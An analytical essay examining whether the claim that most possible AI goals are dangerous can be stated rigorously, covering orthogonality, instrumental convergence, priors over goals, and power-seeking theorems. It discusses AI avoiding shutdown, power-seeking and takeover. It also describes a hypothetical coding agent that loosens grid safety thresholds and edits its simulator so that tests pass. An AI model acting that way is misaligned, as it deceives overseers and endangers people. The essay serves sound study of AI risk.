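# Can the claim that almost all goals are dangerous be made mathematically rigorous?

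## What the claim says and where it comes from

Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that most goals a very capable machine could have would lead to disaster for humanity if the machine pursued them well. They usually state this informally. For example, *The Problem*, a position statement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us", where ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. The usual argument is that a machine with a goal unrelated to people, such as making a huge number of paperclips, could use the matter and energy that people live on, and anyone who might switch it off would be an obstacle. The same applies if the goal is to compute digits of pi and, according to the argument, if it is nearly anything else.

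A mathematician would ask what "most" means here, because there are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can simply count the dangerous and harmless ones. The people who made the claim famous mostly left that question open, and their wording changed over the years.

### From fragile value to a narrow target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the best-known early version of the claim in 2009. *Value is Fragile* argues that a future not shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it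 has helped nobody. The essay claims that there is more than one piece whose loss alone would ruin everything, which is weaker than claiming this of every piece.

Those examples concern goals very close to human values. The essay also claims that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore for a while, settle on the best option they had found and repeat it. Neither claim implies the other, since a small change to human values could be ruinous even if most goals far from them were harmless, and the reverse could also hold. Yudkowsky doesn't define "vast majority" and refers the reader to many other posts for the supporting argument.

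Most later writers draw on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of them, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

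Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

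Bostrom is not quite consistent about how many goals the claim covers. He writes "a wide range" in the formal statement but "almost any final goal" in the sentence that introduces it. These differ because a wide range can still be a minority, as with the countries that have a monarch. He concludes cautiously that we "cannot blithely assume" that a machine calculating pi would leave human interests alone, and that the danger arises when the machine expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating with it.

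Bostrom repeated both theses in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, stresses that Bostrom seems to suppose only that designers *could* give a machine stable, overriding final goals. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), a technical report published by MIRI, uses stronger wording, saying that "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources". This describes what is useful for achieving a goal, and a further argument is needed to show that pursuing the goal is dangerous.

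In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the claim about the machines themselves. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its key sentence, which says the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers train it. On the website MIRI staff made to accompany the book, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes caring about people in the right way as "a small, narrow target". In its examples of near misses, a machine might grant every human wish until somebody wishes for humanity to end, hold people to the value systems of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes. The page also revisits the 2009 example of a mind without boredom, but doesn't consider that outcome plausible, since engineers skilled enough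 to get everything else right could almost surely get boredom right too. The example illustrates how value could be fragile and isn't meant as a forecast.

### Possible, most, probable

At least three statements are in play in this history, and people slide between them:

- Dangerous goals are possible. A highly capable agent could have one.
- Most goals are dangerous.
- The systems people build will probably have dangerous goals.

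We can call them the possibility claim, the majority claim and the prediction. None of them implies the next, as a lottery shows. If you know only that some ticket loses, you can't tell how many do, because a raffle could give a prize to every ticket but one. You would have to check the rules. And even if 999,999 tickets out of a million lose, it doesn't follow that Anna's ticket will probably lose, because that also depends on how she got it. If she drew it at random, her chance of winning is one in a million. If a cousin at the lottery office looked up the winning number and picked out that ticket for her, she will win.

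The orthogonality thesis is a possibility claim. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, from a former reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, gives its form as "there exists at least one possible agent such that", taken over the whole space of designs. It argues in part that if a million bits describe a mind, then "some mind has property P" has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chances to be true. This argument works for any property, as the page notes. It therefore works for kindness as well as for paperclips, and doesn't show which is more common. Bostrom similarly says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it is easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal. MIRI's *Orthogonality*, another page of the book's website, says that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil and others harder.

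MIRI also uses a lottery analogy. Its writers warn against reasoning that good and bad outcomes are equally likely because nobody knows what a superintelligence will want, which is like giving a lottery ticket even odds because it will either win or lose. They are right about that, but we can say a ticket is very unlikely to win because we know that there are many tickets and that a physical process gives each the same chance. Nobody has found a comparable process for goals. *IABIED Book Review* explains the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that one can be sure in an uncertain situation given "the right prior". That is a fair description of the argument, but it leaves open where the prior comes from. One candidate is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them.

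The prediction could also be true without the majority claim, because training might tend to find dangerous goals even if most goals were harmless. Part of MIRI's case relies on this kind of argument. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, also on the book's website, gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, because any of these could have produced a red barn during training. This argument still involves some counting, but only of the drives that fit the training, a much smaller set than all possible goals. Showing that the majority claim had no clear meaning would therefore not answer this argument.

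*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses some advocates of relying on a claim much stronger than the possibility claim, then retreating to the possibility claim when challenged. In a poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people answered that the orthogonality thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. When the author changed the wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how often people confuse the three claims, but the change in answers suggests that readers interpret the phrase "no relationship" differently.

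The same post cites a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles asks why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we will sample from that part of it. This shifts the burden of proof for the missing premise onto anyone who expects us to hit the target. One obvious reason to expect it is that developers are trying to build systems compatible with people. Whether their methods are good enough is disputed, and counting possible goals doesn't settle the dispute.

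### Goals as points in a space

In mathematical terms, a goal is a function that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Writers also call it a utility, reward or value function. Suppose a plot of land can become a garden, a car park or a desert. A goal is then three numbers, say 0.9 for the garden, 0.2 for the car park and 0 for the desert. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, (0.9, 0.2, 0), so the set of all goals is the whole of three-dimensional space. With ten outcomes, the space would have ten dimensions, and the same algebra would apply.

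Suppose the outcome is the share of the plot under grass, which can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many possible outcomes. A goal is then a curve over that interval, and specifying an arbitrary curve takes infinitely many numbers. The space of such goals therefore has infinite dimension, and the ordinary notion of volume works only in finite dimensions.

A probability measure gives each reasonably well-behaved region of a space a number from 0 to 1. The whole space gets 1, and the numbers add up over regions that don't overlap. In the land example, let every value lie between 0 and 1, so that the goals fill a cube, and let the measure of a region be its volume. By symmetry, the goals that rank the garden highest have measure 1/3, so most goals favour something else. But we could choose a different measure. Suppose the garden's value is the largest of three random numbers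 between 0 and 1, while the car park and the desert get one random number each. Each of the five numbers is equally likely to be the largest, and three of them belong to the garden, so the goals that rank the garden highest now have measure 3/5. Changing only the measure has made "most goals favour the garden" true.

A prior is a probability measure that expresses what somebody expects before looking at the particular case. A person who knows only that a machine ranks the three outcomes might use volume as a prior and assign probability 1/3 to the machine ranking the garden first. They would raise that probability after learning that a gardening firm built the machine. Volume by itself only measures regions, so using it as a prior needs a reason.

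An agent optimises a goal when it picks an available action with the highest expected value, which is the probability-weighted average of the values of the action's possible outcomes. Suppose one action leads to the garden or the desert with equal chance, and another leads to the car park for certain. Under the goal (0.9, 0.2, 0), the gamble is worth 0.45 and the safe action 0.2, so the agent gambles. An agent powerful enough to bring about any outcome will bring about one with the highest value, and is called a *maximiser* of the goal. In that limit only the top of the ranking matters, so the agent would still choose the garden if the goal gave the car park 0.89.

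### Four things to fix

A rigorous version of the claim has to specify the space of goals, what counts as "dangerous", what "most" means, and how that meaning relates to real systems. The following sections cover these in order.

The claim's proponents come closest to stating it in full in *Random utility function*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. The entry defines a goal as a computer program that maps a description of an outcome to a number. A goal is drawn at random, with shorter programs more likely to be picked. The thesis is that, with very high probability, the attainable outcome with the highest number has "near-null goodness". This at least specifies a set of possible goals and a probability measure over them. The entry also suggests amendments, such as putting less weight on extremely simple programs or keeping only goals that an agent could feasibly optimise, and each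 amendment gives a different statement to prove. MIRI counts possible states of the world as well as possible goals. The two counts can give different results because many goals may share one best outcome.

The meaning of "dangerous" varies just as much. MIRI fears extinction. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, a world that repeated its best day forever would be a failure even if everyone stayed alive. Other writers are concerned about machines taking power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that others treat as one: that things such as power would help to achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them, and that these agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, since he also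 cares about other people and the rule of law. A defender of the majority claim can reply that those scruples are part of Thorstad's goals and that most goals include no such scruples. That may be true, but it restates the majority claim and so can't prove it.

In everyday speech, "most" means more than half. Mathematicians who say "almost all" commonly mean that the exceptions have measure zero, which is far stronger than 99.9%. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Alexander Turner, who later proved theorems about power-seeking, proposes that unaligned goals "tend to" make catastrophic behaviour optimal, with exceptions such as a goal that an agent serves best by doing nothing. In a footnote, he retracts an earlier phrase, "aligned almost never". With finitely many states and actions, and goals drawn from the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that builds in the fewest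 assumptions), the goals for which human-aligned behaviour is optimal have positive measure. These goals may be very rare, but since their measure is not zero, a true statement in that setting would need an actual number in place of "almost all".

Even if someone proved that 99.9999% of goals are dangerous under some measure, we could conclude nothing about a trained system until someone connected that measure to what training does. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have criticized this step for neural networks.

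## What counts as a goal and what counts as dangerous

In the plot-of-land example, a goal was a list of three numbers, one for each use of the land. Researchers who have tried to prove results about goals assign the numbers to different kinds of objects, and whether "most goals are dangerous" is true can depend on which kind they choose.

### Candidate spaces

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models a world with finitely many states. A goal assigns a reward to each state, so with 50 states the goals form a 50-dimensional space. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits. A reward that arrives t steps from now is usually multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if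 no other policy has a higher expected total. One of the paper's distributions over goals draws each reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also has a model with infinitely many states. Each state of the world is a point in the cube [0,1]<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of degrees of freedom. For example, a state could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. A goal is a continuous function on the cube, so moving the atoms very slightly changes its value only slightly.

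Neither space includes many goals that depend on how an outcome came about. For example, someone who values keeping promises cares whether a payment followed a promise, and the bank balance alone doesn't show that. We can include such goals by assigning a number to each complete history of the world.

A goal could also be a computer program, as in the Alignment Forum's entry on random utility functions, or a setting of the weights in a neural network. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a randomly initialised network that takes in camera images and puts out a reward. In these two spaces many different points specify the same goal, because different programs, or different weights, can compute the same function. (Whether trained networks have goals at all is a separate dispute.)

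A uniform distribution isn't neutral in every space, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot in a grey room can either switch itself off at the start, leaving the room grey, or stay on and paint the room red or blue on each of two days. How many goals make switching off the best choice?

- With rewards for states, a goal is three numbers, for red, blue and grey, and the robot adds up the two days. Its best plan is two days of whichever colour has the highest reward. If the three numbers are independent and uniform, switching off is best for 1/3 of goals.
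- With values for histories, there are five numbers, for red-red, red-blue, blue-red, blue-blue and grey-grey. Switching off is now best for 1/5 of goals.
- Suppose a history also records the commands that the robot's controller sends, and that the switch only cuts power to the arm. The controller can then go on sending "red" or "blue" to a dead arm. There are four histories with the switch off and four with it on, so switching off is best for 1/2 of goals.

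The robot and the room are the same each time, and each distribution is uniform. We can turn any state reward into a value for histories by adding up the rewards from each day, but red-blue is never the single best history under a goal made this way. If we instead draw the five history values uniformly, red-blue is the single best history a fifth of the time.

The share of goals that favour an outcome can similarly depend on whether we sample values or network weights uniformly. Suppose a toy network assigns a garden a value equal to the product of two weights, and a car park a value of 1/4. If the garden's value is uniform between 0 and 1, a quarter of goals favour the car park. If instead the two weights are independently uniform between 0 and 1, about 60% of goals favour it, because the product of two such numbers is usually small.

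Rescaling causes a further problem. An agent that maximises expected value makes the same choices if we double every number in its goal, or add 5 to all of them. The goals (0.9, 0.2, 0) and (0.45, 0.1, 0) therefore lead to the same behaviour, but they are different points, and rescaling a set of goals changes its volume. In the cube of land goals, the ones that rank the garden first fill 1/3 of the volume. If we halve every number in those goals and leave the other goals alone, no agent changes its behaviour. But halving three coordinates divides volume by eight, so the garden goals now fill 1/24 and the others still fill 2/3, which reduces the garden goals' share of the total from 1/3 to 1/17.

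In their continuous model, Cross and colleagues settle which goals count as the same by shifting and stretching each goal until its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This leaves one representative of each family of equivalent goals, but it doesn't supply a measure over those representatives.

### Goals that permit anything

A constant goal gives every outcome the same number, so every policy is optimal for it, including doing nothing and destroying the world. In the finite setting these goals hardly matter, because they form a line through the cube, which has no volume. But they matter a great deal if shorter programs get more probability, because "output 0" is among the shortest useful programs. This is presumably one reason the entry on random utility functions suggests putting less weight on extremely simple programs.

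Values over histories raise a worse problem, because they can make any behaviour optimal. This happens if each history in which the agent behaves exactly that way gets the value 1 and every other history gets 0. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about behaviour we have already observed, since the agent could have a utility function that rates the observed history above all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discussing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, notes that even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises some utility function.

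So in a space this rich, knowing that a machine maximises some goal doesn't help us predict what it will do. Some goals in the space are maximised by twitching, others by sitting still or by obeying every instruction from the owner, and nobody would call all of these goals dangerous.

The natural response is to use a smaller space of goals. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* contrasts Shah's point about preferences over whole histories with an argument of Yudkowsky's about preferences over future states. Marklund and colleagues consider only what they call consequentialist rewards, which depend on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. These outcomes can still be very detailed. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole stream of future prompts, data and logs. Leaving actions out seems reasonable if developers train systems on results, but a proof that does so then depends on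 a premise about how people build AI.

### Four definitions of danger

**Avoiding shutdown.** Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. We can say that a goal favours avoiding shutdown if every optimal policy stays out of that state. We require this of every optimal policy because, under a goal that rewards every state equally, staying on and switching off are both optimal. Whether a goal favours avoiding shutdown can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, while the only alternative gives nothing for one step and then 2 per step for ever. Shutdown is worth γ/(1−γ) and the alternative 2γ<sup>2</sup>/(1−γ), so the goal favours avoiding shutdown only if γ is above 1/2.

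*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats shutdown avoidance as depending on both the goal and the situation. It adds that an agent may have several final goals, and that staying in operation could help with one of them without helping with the set as a whole. A single function over outcomes can represent the whole set, but only if it includes everything the agent cares about.

Cross and colleagues define **η-catastrophe** by comparing the agent's goal g with the human value function f. An optimiser takes g, a starting probability distribution over all states of the world and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. When k = 0, the distribution doesn't change. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is as close as you like to its highest value. The goal g is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution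 and every optimiser, the expected value of f ends up at or below η as k goes to infinity. η can be any number from the lowest value of f up to, but not including, the highest. If η is the lowest value, g is called catastrophic.

In a finite world, this means that every maximiser of g has human value η or less. This is a demanding test. A goal with a thousand terrible maximisers and one good one isn't η-catastrophic, because some optimiser would choose the good one.

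**Falling below a threshold.** Marklund and colleagues compare an agent's performance with two benchmarks. The first, V<sub>0</sub>, is the best expected human value from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best expected human value from a highly capable agent whose *reward function* was chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot maximising a random reward function would do everything in its power to reach outcomes that score highly, and these may look nothing like the world we know. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between V̄ + σ/2 and V<sub>0</sub>, where σ is the standard deviation of human value in the V̄ case.

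These values are averages over possible preferences and environments. The definition therefore rates a way of producing goals, so we need to be careful when applying it to a single goal.

**Catastrophic Goal Pursuit** is Thorstad's name for the strongest claim about power-seeking from the previous section, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue things such as power far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity if they succeeded. The corresponding test for a single goal is whether an agent with that goal would probably pursue power that far, even if it were too incompetent to succeed.

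### Three test goals

The definitions classify even simple cases differently, such as a machine that maximises paperclips, one that makes 32 paperclips and stops, and one that has human values except that it gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea. Thorstad uses the last as an example of a goal that is, strictly speaking, misaligned but not obviously alarming.

| | Maximise paperclips | Make 32 and stop | Extra green tea |
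|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids shutdown | Yes, if it makes more while running | Only until it finishes | Often |
| η-catastrophic | Yes, if all the best worlds for paperclips are bad for people | No, if some good world contains the 32 | No, if the error is small everywhere and η is well below the maximum |
| Below the threshold | Yes, wherever a threshold exists | Yes, wherever a threshold exists | No, if the error is small everywhere |
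| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Probably, if takeover looks feasible | Depends on whether it can be sure it has finished | It might take over, but perhaps not catastrophically |

The most surprising entry is probably the 32 paperclips, which fall below the threshold. Both paperclip goals are the same whatever the designers want, so they carry no information about the designers' preferences. V̄ is defined as the best that any such goal can achieve, and the threshold is at least σ/2 higher. But if the agent made its 32 paperclips and left everything else alone, human value would be about V<sub>0</sub>, so V̄ would be about V<sub>0</sub> too, leaving little or no room for a threshold. The definition is therefore useful only if no goal like this is available. The paper's rule for ties helps to exclude such goals, because the agent takes whichever of the equally good results comes first on a fixed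 list, and that needn't be a world where it did nothing else.

The same machine's goal does not meet the definition of η-catastrophe, since many pleasant worlds contain 32 paperclips. This doesn't make the machine safe, because, as Cross and colleagues point out, a goal that doesn't meet their definition can still lower human value, depending on the optimiser. Their model also leaves out the machine's uncertainty about its count, which could lead it to acquire resources to keep checking, as Bostrom warned. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists easily satisfied goals and goals about only the near future as exceptions to the rule that maximisers try to control everything. "Easily satisfied" has to mean that the machine can reach the maximum value with certainty, or close enough to certainty that it stops trying to improve its chances.

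For green tea we can prove something. Suppose g and f never differ by more than ε. If x is a maximiser of g and y is any other outcome, then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε.

So a perfect maximiser of the tea-loving goal leaves people at most 2ε worse off than the best they could have had. The resulting world might still look absurd. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 0.95 to people when it goes to tea and 1 when it goes to anything else, while the machine values tea at 1.05. The machine would spend everything on tea, and people would get 95% of the best they could have had. Yet if the model contains only the possible ways of dividing up these resources, the goal is catastrophic in Cross and colleagues' sense, because all-tea is the worst world in the model. If the model also includes a dead planet, the goal is only 0.95-catastrophic. Anyone making a claim about η-catastrophe should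 therefore specify η and the worlds the model includes.

An error described as "slightly too much weight" can also be much larger than it sounds. Suppose people care about tea only up to a few cups a day, but the machine's goal adds a millionth of a point for every further cup. This hardly matters in a kitchen, but with a planet's resources the tea could outweigh everything else in the goal, including the harm of disempowering everyone. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping, and argues that its defenders need to show why training would produce errors of this kind and not just small ones. Grace notes that people's values differ, so human values fill a region rather than a single point. A future controlled by a machine with values inside that region might be no worse for you than one controlled by other people. How far outside the region a machine's values can safely fall is an open question.

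Shutdown avoidance is a poor guide to harm. Even a machine with the right values would avoid shutdown if it could do more good by staying on, for example when somebody is about to switch it off by mistake. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a formal account of when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers others.

### The same goal at different levels of power

Cross and colleagues describe a machine that sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains arrive. People give 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train turning (depending on which), and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The machine's goal has the same numbers except that it gives the crash a value of 1. One of the optimisers in the paper, the Boltzmann optimiser, makes the probability of each state proportional to its starting probability times e<sup>kg</sup>. Suppose that the crash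 starts with a probability of 1% and the other three states with 33% each. As the machine gets more powerful, we get:

| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.001 |

The goal is catastrophic by the definition, yet people are better off with the machine at k = 10 than with no machine. Judging by average results up to that point, more power looks like an improvement, although the crash is already becoming more likely. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, that a suitably limited agent can beat V<sub>0</sub> even when its reward function carries very little information about what the designers want.

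They also describe how an agent's competence causes the harm. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. An agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

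The environment matters as much as the agent's capability. If the only possible outcomes are the states of a workshop with one reel of wire, then the best outcome for a paperclip maximiser is a box of paperclips. The same goal is lethal when the outcomes include what happens to the rest of the planet. Whether a goal is dangerous therefore depends on both capability and environment, and the claim that most goals are dangerous is incomplete until both are specified. The three mathematical definitions all set capability at its maximum. One assumes an optimal policy, another lets k go to infinity, and the third assumes an agent that knows the true environment and finds the best policy for it.

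Catastrophic goals differ in how much power the optimiser needs before they lead to harm, and taking the limit hides this difference. At the junction, a crash becomes more likely than both trains going straight when k reaches about 35. If the machine valued the crash at 0.91 instead of 1, this would happen at about 350, and by moving that value closer to 0.9 we can make the required k as large as we like. So no single level of power is enough for every catastrophic goal to lead to harm. A probability measure over goals partly solves this problem. Suppose that 90% of goals are η-catastrophic under some measure, and fix an optimiser and a starting distribution. Then there is a finite k beyond which expected human value stays below η + 0.01 for at least 89% of goals. This is because the set of goals for which it stays below that level at every power from k onward grows with k and eventually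 includes each η-catastrophic goal, so the set's measure tends to a limit of at least 90%.

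## Counting goals when there are finitely many outcomes

If a machine can choose among only finitely many outcomes, one version of the majority claim has a short proof. Suppose there are N outcomes, and the machine's goal gives each one a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, for example uniformly between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, so we can assume that exactly one outcome has the highest value. Because all the values are drawn in the same way, each outcome has the same chance of being the highest, 1/N. If B of the outcomes are bad for people, the highest-valued outcome is bad with probability B/N.

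So the probability that a goal is dangerous equals the share of outcomes that are bad. With 1,000,000 outcomes of which 10 are good, 99.999% of goals are dangerous. This holds whether the distribution of values is uniform, bell-shaped or very lopsided, because only the order of the values matters.

The distribution of values does have to be continuous. Suppose a coin toss gives each outcome the value 0 or 1. About half a million outcomes then tie for best, and all ten good outcomes get a 0 for only one goal in 1,024. The other 99.9% of goals have at least one good maximiser, so they don't meet the definition of η-catastrophic, which requires every maximiser to be bad. Yet a machine that picks at random among the tied outcomes still picks a bad one 99.999% of the time.

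The result also depends on how we list the outcomes. We could sort the 999,990 bad ones into three classes, say extinction, permanent captivity and a world where people survive without anything they value, and put the ten good ones into a fourth. If we treat these four classes as the outcomes and draw one value for each, the probability of a dangerous goal drops to 75%. We could also split each good outcome into a million versions that differ in what people do with their lives. With 10,000,000 good outcomes and 999,990 bad ones, only about 9% of goals would be dangerous. The proof is valid for each list, but we have to choose the list ourselves, and any rule that assigns equal probabilities has this problem.

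If the outcomes are arrangements of the atoms on Earth, nearly all goals are dangerous, because nearly all possible arrangements contain no living people. But a typical goal of this kind gives unrelated values to two worlds that differ only in the position of one atom. A paperclip maximiser gives the same value to all arrangements with the same number of paperclips. Goals like this, which are the usual examples of dangerous goals, have probability zero under this prior.

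### Swapping rewards

The best-known theorems in this area replace the list of outcomes with a world that the agent moves through. Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the agent's action and possibly chance.

We can compare policies by counting visits. A policy's *visit distribution* lists how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted by γ just as later rewards are. Suppose γ is 1/2 and a robot starts in a red room. If it stays there forever, it makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to red. If it alternates between the red room and a blue one, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to red and 2/3 to blue. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. With rewards of 0.6 for red and 0.9 for blue, staying has a value of 1.2 and alternating has a value of 1.4.

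At a fork, each action makes a set of visit distributions available. Suppose the left turn leads to the red room, and the robot can stay in the red room but must leave the blue one after one step. The right turn leads to a green room with a yellow one next to it, and the robot can stay in either. If we rename red as green and blue as yellow, the robot can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also stay in the yellow room. The set on the right then *contains a copy of* the set on the left. The renaming must swap states in pairs, so that doing it twice changes nothing.

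If going left is strictly better for a goal, swapping red's reward with green's and blue's with yellow's produces a goal for which going right is strictly better. Different goals stay different after the swap, because a second swap restores the originals. So each goal for which left is strictly better can be matched with a separate goal for which right is strictly better.

There are infinitely many goals of both kinds, so we need finite sets to compare them. Turner and colleagues use the *orbit* of a goal, which is the set of all goals we get by permuting its rewards among the states. With N states, an orbit has at most N! members. They use "for most" to mean that, in every orbit, right is strictly better for at least as many goals as left is.

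This is weaker than it sounds, because it allows a draw. A goal that gives every state the same reward is alone in its orbit and favours neither side, and the condition holds because zero is at least zero. (Thorstad's restatement of the definition has a strict inequality sign, which this goal would violate, although his wording agrees with the original.)

Turner and colleagues use *power* to mean roughly how well an optimal agent can do from a state, averaged over a distribution of goals. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent cares about the distant future, a dead end has power 1/2, a choice between two end states has 2/3 and a choice among three has 3/4. An action that gives the agent more power isn't always optimal for more goals. In one of their examples, one action can lead to three end states and another to only two of those three. The first action gives more power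 but is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a longer route to the two end states that both actions can reach.

### One shutdown state and three others

The simplest application is to shutdown. Suppose a robot cares only about its long-run average reward, and can end up in a garden, a kitchen or a garage, or switched off. Its goal gives these four end states the values 10, 7, 4 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 10 in 3! = 6 of the 4! = 24 possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

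Turner and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that at least as many permutations favour staying on as do not. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a minimum ratio. Suppose that n different permutations each turn any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and that no two of the resulting goals coincide. Then at least n times as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown. In our example n is 3, because we can swap shutdown's value with that of the garden, the kitchen or the garage. With 99 other end states, n would be 99.

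Turner and Tadepalli also dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their proof needs only a procedure that takes a setting as input, chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, and is *retargetable* from A to B. This means that a fixed permutation turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. Choosing the outcome with the highest value is retargetable, but so is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A only if the number is 1. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable. The theorem is therefore very general and has little to do with goals in particular.

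They illustrate it with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which finding treasure takes long exploration. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can redirect it to another room. Algorithms that explore better can learn to go wherever the reward is. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most permutations of the rewards lead such an agent to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, which would explain why the harmlessness of less capable agents, such as those of 2022, is poor evidence against the theorem.

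The result can reverse depending on what we permute. Suppose the agent in this game has five opening moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder at once. If we reward the opening moves themselves and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, it dies under four fifths of permutations. If we reward the final screens instead, it survives under most permutations. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over moves as less worrying and less useful, since people want machines that achieve results. The theorem depends on this reasonable guess about how developers will train AI.

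### Which priors the count covers

Whether 18 out of 24 permutations gives a probability of 18/24 depends on the prior. If permuting the outcomes leaves the prior unchanged, all 24 goals in an orbit are equally likely, so the robot prefers to stay on with probability 3/4. The prior has this symmetry if each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same distribution. It also has this symmetry if a fixed list of values is assigned to the outcomes in uniformly random order, even though the values are then not independent.

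Many reasonable priors are not symmetric. Suppose a heater has four settings, off, low, medium and high, and its controller's goal is equally likely to be maximising heat or minimising it. Off is then best with probability 1/2, twice the probability given by counting permutations, because this prior excludes goals that rank low or medium first. Priors that favour goals with short descriptions, or goals that training tends to produce, are generally not symmetric either.

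Turner and colleagues state their theorems for any prior, which makes them easy to misinterpret. For the heater, the theorems mean only that if we relabel the settings in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting priors make "off" the less likely choice as make it the more likely one. We can't infer anything from this about the prior we started with. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice. They also point out that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad behaviour.

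### Counting only what training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the count. They start with the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. States that the agent never visited in training can have any reward, they argue, so permuting those rewards always gives another compatible goal. (This needs some care. If the agent could have visited a state in training but didn't, a huge reward there would make its training behaviour suboptimal.)

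Now the agent reaches a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. In this model it collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can revisit some other states indefinitely. All rewards are zero or more. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal, and pick another state where the agent's discounted visits could add up to more than one. For example, a state that it reaches on its second step and never leaves qualifies if γ is above 1/2. The state we picked must have a lower reward than shutdown, or the agent would have gone there instead. If we swap the two rewards, carrying on becomes optimal.

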